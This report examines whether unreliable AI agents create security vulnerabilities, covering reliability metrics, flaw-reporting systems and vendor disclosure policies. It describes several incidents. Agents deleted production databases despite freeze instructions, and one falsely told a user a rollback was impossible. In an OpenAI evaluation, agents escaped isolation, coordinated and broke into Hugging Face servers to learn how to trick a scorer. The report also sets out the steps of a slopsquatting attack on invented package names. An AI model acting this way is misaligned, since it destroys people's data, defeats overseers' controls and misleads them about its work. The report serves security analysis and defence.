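| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how one reads these scales. GPT-5.5 closed nearly half of the distance between GPT-5.2's accuracy and a perfect score, and about 40% of the corresponding distance in overall reliability, so the two improved at fairly similar rates for these models on this benchmark. Outcome consistency improved much less, and safety did not improve.

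The table's percentages are based on few tasks and runs. "Clean" refers to the 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in which other researchers had found no errors, such as wrong answer keys. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the percentages appear to come from three, because 79.5% is 62 out of 78 runs and no whole number out of 130 gives that figure. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, and the difference in safety comes from four runs with a violation for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. One more mixed task for GPT-5.5 would erase the difference in consistency, and one more violation by GPT-5.2 could erase the difference in safety.

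GPT-5.5 does worse on the harder benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model lists a second set of scores, evidently for GAIA, with 62.8% for accuracy, 0.61 for consistency and 0.79 for overall reliability.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers only two benchmarks, neither about biomedical analysis, and tests each with a single framework around the model. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Where they could, the researchers switched off the randomness in how a model chooses its words, so agents that use it may be less consistent than these figures suggest. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so later ones may have narrowed the gap.

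### The refund example

The submission's main example is an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions. The agent approves it three times and denies it twice. The researchers call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently, and they say it also creates legal liability. The agent's outcome consistency on this task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, whether approval or denial is the correct decision, because success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same score.

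For security, however, it matters which decision was wrong. Suppose the policy forbids the refund, but the agent approves it 60% of the time. A customer who is refused can ask again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, after two requests and 94% after three. The customer needs no technical skill and may not realise that they are exploiting anything.

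If the policy instead allows the refund, the agent is turning away 40% of requests from customers who are owed money, and some of those customers will give up. That is bad service and possibly unlawful, but nobody has bypassed a control or obtained anything they were not entitled to. The consistency metric gives the same score in both situations.

Rabanser and colleagues use the same example in their paper and describe the harm as damage to the airline's reputation and potential legal liability. They don't call it a vulnerability there, and they state that they did not evaluate attacks. Their study is therefore good evidence that agents are unreliable, but the claim that this makes them vulnerable depends on the argument in the submission.

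The paper shows the connection better with the example of an airline whose rules require the agent to verify every caller's identity before opening an account. One caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent skips the check and changes the booking. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but someone who guessed a booking reference could get into a stranger's account the same way. This ordinary lapse shows that the airline was relying on the model to enforce a rule. The tool builder could remove the weakness by making the software refuse access until the caller has passed the check.

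### What the researchers borrow from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars worried about failures without attackers long before language models existed. The Princeton researchers found the same four concerns in all three fields:

- In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires flight software to behave deterministically, so that the same conditions always produce the same response. Certification also sets stricter limits for worse outcomes. The target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight hours.
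- Nuclear engineers require a reactor's protection system to respond identically whenever conditions call for a shutdown. They also carry out probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is.
- In the car industry, a standard known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) deals with cases where every component works as designed and the car still does something unsafe.

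SOTIF, the car standard, is the closest parallel for handling failures in language model agents. Open WebUI closes a report if a tool worked as designed and the agent used it harmfully. SOTIF requires engineers to deal with that kind of event, because a car that misreads a road is dangerous even if none of its parts is defective.

Princeton University researchers base their recommendations on these practices. They recommend that deployers set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from testing to real work, and retest it regularly, since model providers often release updates and a more accurate model may be less consistent. They also recommend that deployers report incidents, as pilots do through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and require higher reliability from agents that work alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if somebody reviews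 its work, but may be unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. For critical infrastructure, the researchers suggest 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and in March 2026 they judged that no agent was close to that level.

Such levels of reliability are hard even to test for. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent successes in a row, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. To show a success rate above 99.999% with the same confidence, the tester needs about 300,000. Five runs of 26 airline tasks provide only 130 trials.

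The analogy is also incomplete because classical reliability engineering assumes that people agree on what counts as a failure, know roughly how others will use the system and can specify its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that none of this yet holds for agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or request. They offer their metrics as a working substitute while engineers develop something more formal.

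### From a threat to a vulnerability

The submission makes a fairly strong case that unreliable agents threaten security properties such as availability. An agent that deletes a database by mistake makes the data just as unavailable as an attacker would. But a threat to a security property isn't necessarily a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's definition, a vulnerability must also be a weakness that can be exploited, so a flood that threatens a data centre's availability would not get a CVE number.

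The researchers' examples differ in how exploitable they are. Inconsistent refunds are exploitable if customers can keep asking, and sensitivity to wording is exploitable because a person can try different phrasings until one works. An agent's inability to recognise when it is likely to fail doesn't directly help an attacker, but it removes a warning that might have stopped an attack. If an agent deletes files at random and no outsider can influence or predict when, an attacker may have nothing to exploit, however bad the loss.

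The dependability taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues supports the researchers a little more. It defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm, and the external fault can be an accident, such as a network time-out. An agent that responded to a time-out by inventing the missing data would therefore have a vulnerability even without an attacker, though most of the tested agents handled time-outs well. A chance error on an unchanged input, like the one on cluster 7, would not qualify because it involves no external fault.

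Anthropic (2026) also wrote to CAISI about agents that do harm without any attack, but drew a different conclusion about terminology. In one of its examples, an agent that the deployer has barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read. US government guidance defines a cybersecurity incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority", and Anthropic says a properly deployed agent arguably has that authority even when it acts against the operator's wishes. It asks NIST to develop new terms for these failures. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also found that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

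Anthropic and the Princeton researchers therefore agree that government guidance should deal with such harm, but they disagree about whether "vulnerability" is the right word for its cause.

OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks. Its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models includes both prompt injection and misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that appears credible. This gives some support to the view that a wrong answer can be a security matter. But the list is meant to help developers decide what to guard against, so it can reasonably be broader than a catalogue of flaws in particular products.

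A more reliable agent can also be less secure. The agent described earlier that always fails on the same one of 1,000 datasets has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. The agent that fails 5% of the time on every dataset scores (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81, over many runs. The first agent is more accurate and more consistent, but an attacker who knows which dataset it fails on can exploit it more easily than the second.

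The researchers prefer failures confined to a fixed set of tasks because a deployer can find those tasks and add safeguards. This is sensible, but an attacker can look for them too. Whether the first agent is safer in practice depends on whether the deployer or an attacker finds the bad dataset first, and none of the twelve metrics measures that.

### Ranking failures without an attacker

Maintainers have a practical reason to resist the broader definition. In the figures above, GPT-5.5 failed 16 of 78 runs on τ-bench. If every error counted as a vulnerability, that short test would produce 16 vulnerability reports, and maintainers could no longer use the label to decide which to read first. A refund to the wrong person would have the same status as a booking for the wrong seat. Most of the reports would also have no obvious fix, unlike the gap in OpenClaw's denylist, which its developers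 closed by changing the code.

Safety engineers address the first part of this complaint by ranking failures according to probability and severity, whether or not anyone intended harm. The study's safety score works the same way. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its risk is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and a deployer can compare this with the risk from another agent or another kind of mistake.

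Multiplying frequency by severity can produce rankings that few organisations would accept. Suppose a file-management agent puts documents in the wrong folder in 4% of tasks, with severity 0.25, and permanently deletes a shared drive in 0.1% of tasks, with severity 1. The risks are 0.01 and 0.001, so misfiling appears ten times worse than deletion. On this scale, the worst outcome counts for only four times as much as a minor one, but losing a shared drive may do thousands of times more harm than having to move a document back.

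Aviation largely avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each class of severity. A deployer could do the same, accepting misfiling in up to 5% of tasks but deletion in no more than one in a million. The agent would then meet the first limit but exceed the second by a factor of 1,000, so the deployer would address deletion first. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a similar hard constraint, under which a good average elsewhere cannot offset any decline in the safety scores.

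Calling unreliability a security problem need not make ranking impossible. The harder problem is estimating the probabilities. A deployer can estimate how often accidents happen by counting failures in ordinary use, but that count doesn't show how often someone will trigger a weakness on purpose. Obeying hidden instructions would rank near the bottom by this count, because such instructions are rare in ordinary use. But once someone who wants a false label starts submitting datasets that contain them, their frequency depends on that person's choices. Ranking accidents and attacks on a single list therefore still requires working out whether an outsider could trigger each weakness.

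## The view that every flaw belongs in one reporting system

A laboratory that finds the wrong label on cluster 7 may not know which of the four causes produced it. It therefore can't tell whether it has found a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or a chance error, or who would accept a report. Supporters of a third view think the laboratory shouldn't have to settle this before reporting the flaw. They argue that outsiders need a place to report any flaw, whatever people call it, and that somebody must be obliged to act on the report.

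The main statement of this view is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that many researchers who find a flaw tell nobody, or tell only one developer when other companies' systems share the problem. According to Stanford HAI's article *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), flaws range from hallucinations to racial bias in medical imaging, and reports of them tend to get lost in a developer's email or end up on social media.

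### One form for every kind of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built to put the proposal into practice. It defines a flaw as a set of "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy need not concern security. An unwritten expectation that a cell-labelling agent will name cells correctly counts as an implicit policy. The flaw need not involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet.

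A report identifies the system and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's output, Longpre and Appel also want the report to state how often the bad output appears. On the FLARE-AI site, reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Their answers sort reports into four types, apparently as follows.

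| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No malicious use is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

All four causes of the wrong label fit in this table. The overwritten raw data would be a real-world incident, and a chance error that someone caught in time would probably be a hazard. The hidden instruction would be a vulnerability or a security incident, depending on whether anyone had relied on the label.

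The gene-dropping bug is harder to classify. It is a vulnerability if a stranger can choose which genes disappear, but a biologist filling in the form may not realise that a stranger can do so, and may report the bug as a hazard. The system accepts every flaw but still depends on the reporter to judge whether a stranger could exploit it. Some of the academics Longpre and colleagues consulted had a similar worry about asking reporters what caused a flaw, since outsiders often cannot know.

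After completing the form, the reporter can download the report or send it to several recipients at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists government agencies, incident databases, model-hosting platforms and developers among the possible recipients. Tags can help route the reports. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta subscribes to all reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency subscribes to all those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

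The one exception is reports involving child sexual abuse material, which FLARE-AI does not accept because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI directs reporters to specialised authorities instead.

### Adoption since 2025

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems accepted reports only about the operator's own products. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a researcher whose finding affected several companies had to fill in several forms.

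FLARE-AI is meant to replace that work with a single submission, but it is at an early stage. The paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients. But when the site opened on 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called it a demo that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The 2025 proposal also included a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route reports and decide how long to keep sensitive ones private. FLARE-AI automates the routing, but somebody still has to decide about disclosure.

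The US government has also been building central systems, but for software vulnerabilities. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) describes a federal clearinghouse, announced in July 2026, for coordinating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scheduled a new reporting platform for 17 September. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA will require anyone reporting a vulnerability to it to use that platform after 17 November. Neither system has an obvious place for a wrong cell label with no patch to distribute.

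The reporting form has advanced further than any obligation to act on reports. FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it cannot make the recipient investigate or fix anything. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that in July 2026 five cybersecurity bodies from four countries published a guide to running a disclosure programme. The guide is advisory, and many companies do not yet have a disclosure programme.

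### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They chose the vendors from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. They found no disclosure channel at 96 vendors (36%) and collected policy documents from the other 168, though some of these documents contained only a contact address.

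Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. In these vendors' policies, Piao and colleagues recorded 140 statements that a particular kind of flaw was in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for six kinds of flaw. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
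| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are calculated from only 14 mentions of prompt injection, 11 of jailbreaks and 7 of hallucination, not from all 264 vendors. Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination in their introduction, but their counts and a later passage give 14%. Both figures refer to a single policy that accepted hallucinations.

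A vendor whose policy is silent on AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group whose policies had not caught up with AI. One of them, the maker of the code editor Cursor, had still fixed a flaw that let an injected prompt run arbitrary code. Only seven vendors explicitly refused all AI reports. The survey covers policies only up to about August 2025, so it misses later changes such as Google's separate AI reward programme.

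Among vendor policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of policies that don't, though committing to reply promptly doesn't oblige a vendor to fix the flaw.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. They concluded that vendors concentrate on technical flaws while most public incidents concern content, such as toxic or false statements. The mismatch is well supported, but content accounted for less than half of the incidents. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%, and a different grouping in the same paper gives 47%. Content was still the largest group on either count, and only 5% of vendors accepted reports about it.

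Some of this mismatch may come from the database, which relies heavily on news coverage. Journalists can easily see a chatbot's offensive reply, but they may not learn of a data leak that a company repairs without telling anyone. The technical group, which accounts for 29% of incidents, also combines attacks on AI systems with failures caused by a lack of capability or robustness. An agent that mislabels cells because it lacks the ability to do the job well could count as technical even though no security problem is involved.

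### Microsoft's separate content categories

Eight vendors in the survey, including OpenAI and GitHub, kept AI problems out of their security programmes but offered another way to report them, without a reward. Microsoft's version of this compromise is more detailed. Alongside its severity table for security vulnerabilities, Microsoft lists 11 categories of content-related issue, including hate speech, self-harm, fairness and election integrity. Staff decide whether each reported issue is in scope for investigation but don't rate its severity. They consider the depth of the model's answer, how available the information already was and how the user interacted with the system.

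The compromise gives reporters a way to report flaws without treating every bad answer as a vulnerability. It is less useful for accidental errors in data analysis. The closest category is "Information Integrity", which covers false, misleading or incomplete content, but only if it was "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". If an agent confuses two types of cell by chance, neither the agent nor the laboratory that publishes the result has that intent. The category might apply if somebody deliberately caused the same error by hiding an instruction in the metadata.

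Other categories do not depend on intent. "Fairness" covers worse service for particular demographic groups, so it might apply to an agent that mislabels cells more often in samples from patients of one ethnicity. Microsoft also says that its list isn't exhaustive and that it welcomes reports about safety and societal harm. Microsoft could therefore accept a report about the mislabelled cluster, but a biologist reading the categories would have little reason to expect that.

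### Too many reports

Maintainers already struggle with the number of reports they receive under narrow definitions of a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites one engineer's count of 174 new CVE entries a day in early 2026, up from an average of 132 a day in 2025.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of broad reporting at the DEF CON hacking conference. In August 2024, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. The reviewers compared judging each report to a small peer review. To manage the workload, they started with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the reporter had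 shown one example of a known problem rather than a systematic failure.

Payment affected the volume of reports. The organisers introduced $50 rewards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 rewards for systematic flaws, and soon received many jailbreaks. At the end of the first day they stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer, frustrated by the early rejections and the new rule, then produced systematic demonstrations and earned a total of $2,350. This suggests that reviewers can control a broad intake by asking for better evidence, though these reviewers had the advantage of being in the same room as the reporters.

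Sending each report to everyone affected saves the reporter time but also creates more work for the recipients. If 200 reports each go to ten organisations, and every organisation checks its own copies, they do 2,000 reviews in total. A coordination centre that checked each report once before passing it on would avoid much of this duplication, but it would need funding for staff.

### No single fix, and results that do not repeat

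Two vendors in the survey by Piao and colleagues excluded some AI flaws because they were impossible to patch. OpenAI's policy, for example, describes model safety problems as unsuitable for a bug bounty because developers cannot fix them directly. Google has argued that the risk of abuse often comes with the feature itself.

At DEF CON, though, reports about outputs sometimes led to a specific repair. While processing these reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter with a more permissive setting than they expected, which they would have missed if they had closed every jailbreak report unread. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. A guaranteed refusal would have been safer.

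Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and that its documentation could be read as supporting that use. The reviewers changed the documentation to rule it out. This may protect a careful user, but it did not improve the model's legal advice. It also brings back the problem of the builder who promises little, because a vendor can remove a flaw by narrowing the claims that the flaw contradicts. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation should prohibit any use for which it cannot judge reports. Under that rule, a company selling a cell-labelling agent would need reviewers who know some cell biology.

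Five vendors gave poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI flaws. An engineer who runs the laboratory's agent once and gets the right label may reasonably close the report. Longpre and Appel propose reporting a rate instead. Suppose the agent mislabels cluster 7 in 3 of 20 independent runs on the same data. The observed error rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 36%. This estimate is imprecise, but the engineer can use it to judge roughly how many runs to try.

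The same approach can test a repair. If the error rate were still 15%, the chance of 20 correct runs would be 0.85^20, or about 4%, so that result would be fairly good evidence of improvement. But if the true rate had been 5% before the repair, an agent whose repair had no effect would still produce 20 correct runs about 36% of the time, and the engineer would need a longer test. Reporters also need to keep every run. Submitting only the failures can make a rare error look common, which is why the DEF CON organisers logged all prompts and outputs.

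### Measuring lost reports

The case for a single system rests on the claim that separate channels lose important reports, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Piao and colleagues studied written policies, and people may never have tried to report the incidents that fall outside them. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect of FLARE-AI on reporting rates and triage to future work.

Vendors hold much of the missing data. For each report, they could publish the type of flaw, where they sent the report, how long they took to handle it and what they changed. Researchers could then check whether reports that vendors closed as out of scope described flaws that later caused harm. Researchers could also run a controlled test by submitting the same set of known flaws through the separate channels and through a shared system, then counting how many reached a team able to act in each case.

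Flaws that nobody reports are harder to count, but ecologists have a similar problem with animals they never catch, and their method could give a rough estimate. If two channels independently receive reports of n₁ and n₂ different flaws, and m flaws appear in both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If one channel has 40 flaws, the other has 30, and 6 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 flaws. The two channels together contain 64 of these, leaving about 136 unreported. If easily noticed flaws are more likely to reach both channels, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

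A raw total would also count a misspelt gene name and a wrong diagnosis as equal losses. To find out whether the important reports go missing, researchers would have to repeat the calculation for serious flaws alone. They would then need a severity rating for every report, including the content issues that Microsoft leaves unrated.

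## Does a security failure need an attacker?

An agent can destroy data or unlock a door for the wrong person when nobody is attacking it. The three views differ on whether to call this a security failure. Cases in which agents did serious harm with no outside attacker help test these views, as do ordinary errors that stay harmless until somebody exploits them.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change on the production systems that real users rely on.

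The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes. It still had permission to write to the live database, and it ran destructive commands. Nothing enforced those instructions, and this freeze on changes seems to have existed only as text for the model to read. If the platform had withdrawn write access during the freeze, the database would have rejected the commands.

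The agent also produced fake data and told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Much of this account comes from Lemkin's social media posts.

Both sides have given accounts of an incident in April 2026. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes booking and customer-records software for car rental firms. He writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

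The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume turned out to hold the production database. A single request deleted it in nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The backups were deleted too, and PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

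Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and confirms the main facts. The deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out, as it would have for any script. The deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept separate disaster backups off site and later recovered the data.

Crane complains that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but accepts that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion. But none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists allows domain changes while forbidding deletion, so Crane seems to be right that tokens could not be limited by operation.

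Railway already gave people using its website 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

When Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, although Crane treats it as a confession. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in the same way it writes any other text, and Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback existed. The request and the token's scope are better evidence, and both sides agree on them.

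Neither deletion involved an attacker, but the one at PocketOS exposed a weakness that an attacker could have used. Anyone who stole the token could have deleted the same volume with the same request.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In both deletions, the agent used access that somebody had given it, knowingly or not. In July 2026, however, agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a difficult set of tasks, to test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep them off the internet.

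OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around this isolation, exchanged findings on an improvised message board, and entered both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do any of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, had full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

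OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and described the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

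In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for breaking into another company was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the break-in did not help their scores.

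OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, in which agents had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings instead of doing the task as intended. Hard tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

Several safeguards were also missing. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of written reasoning to these tests, and it estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later tested the models with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. According to Axios, staff had received a warning on 27 June and decided not to stop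 the evaluation.

The evidence about motives is fairly strong, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. They did not check how far the intrusion went or whether the safeguards worked, so claims about both rely largely on OpenAI's own account.

Whether Hugging Face had an attacker depends on what "attacker" means. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the agents seem to have been pursuing test scores rather than trying to cause damage. But some agents continued after writing that the access was arguably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. Neither "accident" nor "malice" therefore describes the incident well.

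If malice requires a wish to do harm, the Hugging Face intrusion was probably not an attack as Avižienis and colleagues define the word. The flaws in Hugging Face's software were vulnerabilities by their definition, whatever the agents intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* quotes a similar lesson from OpenAI's technical report, that organisations should stop assuming sophisticated intrusions need continuous human direction.

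### Invented package names

Some errors are harmless until an attacker exploits them. The best-studied example involves packages, bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public registries. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

Suppose the laboratory's agent is about to label its cell clusters and needs some software for the job. The model may name a package that sounds right but does not exist. An attacker can prepare for that error in advance:

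1. The attacker puts many programming questions to a model and records the package names that it invents.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package to the registry under one of those names.
3. Later, the laboratory's agent faces a similar question, and its model invents the same name.
4. The agent runs the install command. The registry supplies the attacker's package, and the malicious code runs on the laboratory's machine.

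If the attacker had not registered the package name, the install command would have failed with an error, and the agent would have lost a few seconds. The model's mistake is the same in both cases. An agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this check protects the laboratory only until an attacker registers the name.

Programmers call it slopsquatting when an attacker registers a package name that a language model made up. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It resembles an older trick, typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for somebody to type it by mistake.

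Spracklen and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!* They gave 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 two sets of programming questions and collected 576,000 samples of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. Most of these names (81%) each came from just one model, so they would have been useful to an attacker only against that model's users.

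Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named were invented, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model in the group no longer did much worse than the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

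Churilov's method was more careful than most. He checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. Earlier versions of the study had relied on old lists of packages, and the new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Companies have since released stronger models, which may invent fewer names. The study also reused questions that had been public since the earlier work, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

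Which invented names recur matters more to an attacker than how many there are. All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering one of them could expose users of several companies' models to an attack. The registries' rules block some names, however. Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on this scale would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

Attackers can exploit the package names that models invent, but the evidence so far suggests that few do. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. Churilov's own list was accidentally public during that time, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the unpublished ones. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed, and somebody registered one more with malware after the tests. A registration also doesn't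 show that anyone installed the package.

The same thing can happen with skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular kind of task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that agents asked to recommend a skill sometimes invent one, and that the invented names are not random. This is more dangerous in one way, because the agent that recommends the skill is often the one that installs and runs it. Attackers may also be able to cause these errors deliberately. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that a malicious skill can steer an agent towards invented packages.

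### The weekly pass

Another error of this kind could give a stranger access to a home. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that controls a smart lock. The lock's software can give a guest permanent access or access between a start and an end time, but not recurring access. When a user asked for a weekly pass for a guest, the agent granted permanent access when it should have explained that a weekly pass was impossible.

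The agent made two other mistakes with the same lock. A user asked for one hour's access for Tom the next morning, and the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that did not exist. Another asked for access for Tom "tomorrow" without giving a time, and the agent gave him access for the whole day instead of asking when. The invalid date would probably have locked Tom out, which is annoying but safe. The whole-day access, like the first mistake, gave someone more access than the user had asked for.

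Feng and colleagues studied how agents handle harmless everyday requests, with no attacker involved. They sorted possible requests into groups: valid ones, ones the tool can't carry out, and ones that leave out something essential. They then reworded the requests without changing the meaning, used a small model to pick the wordings most likely to cause problems, and tried up to five per group on the agent. The tools were simulated by a benchmark called ToolEmu, so the tests could not affect real systems.

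An agent built on GPT-4o-mini made at least one error in 63% to 72% of the smart-home groups and 55% to 57% of the healthcare groups. Each group had five attempts, so the error rate per attempt was lower. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to fail, a 57% chance of at least one error would correspond to an error rate of about 16% per attempt. The rate in everyday use is probably lower still, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult wordings. The models are also old by now.

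A public catalogue nevertheless lists the weekly pass as a security problem. Promptfoo's *Agent API Goal Divergence* summarises the paper and calls the error a "vulnerability" that occurs "under benign usage conditions". The entry has no CVE number or severity rating, and Promptfoo documents no independent reproduction of the results. The entry shows that some people in security already use "vulnerability" for failures without an attacker, but it doesn't settle whether that usage is right.

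A flaw in how an agent interprets ordinary requests can arguably be called a security failure, because someone could exploit it without hacking anything. Suppose a cleaner knows that the agent controlling a lock grants permanent access when asked for a "weekly pass". The cleaner can suggest that the owner ask for one, which is a natural request, and the owner will grant permanent access in good faith.

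### When an error becomes exploitable

The invented package and the weekly pass have three things in common, and together they turn an ordinary error into an exploitable weakness:

- The error recurs predictably, so that someone can plan around it.
- An attacker can reach it, either by influencing what goes into the agent or by controlling what the wrong output points to.
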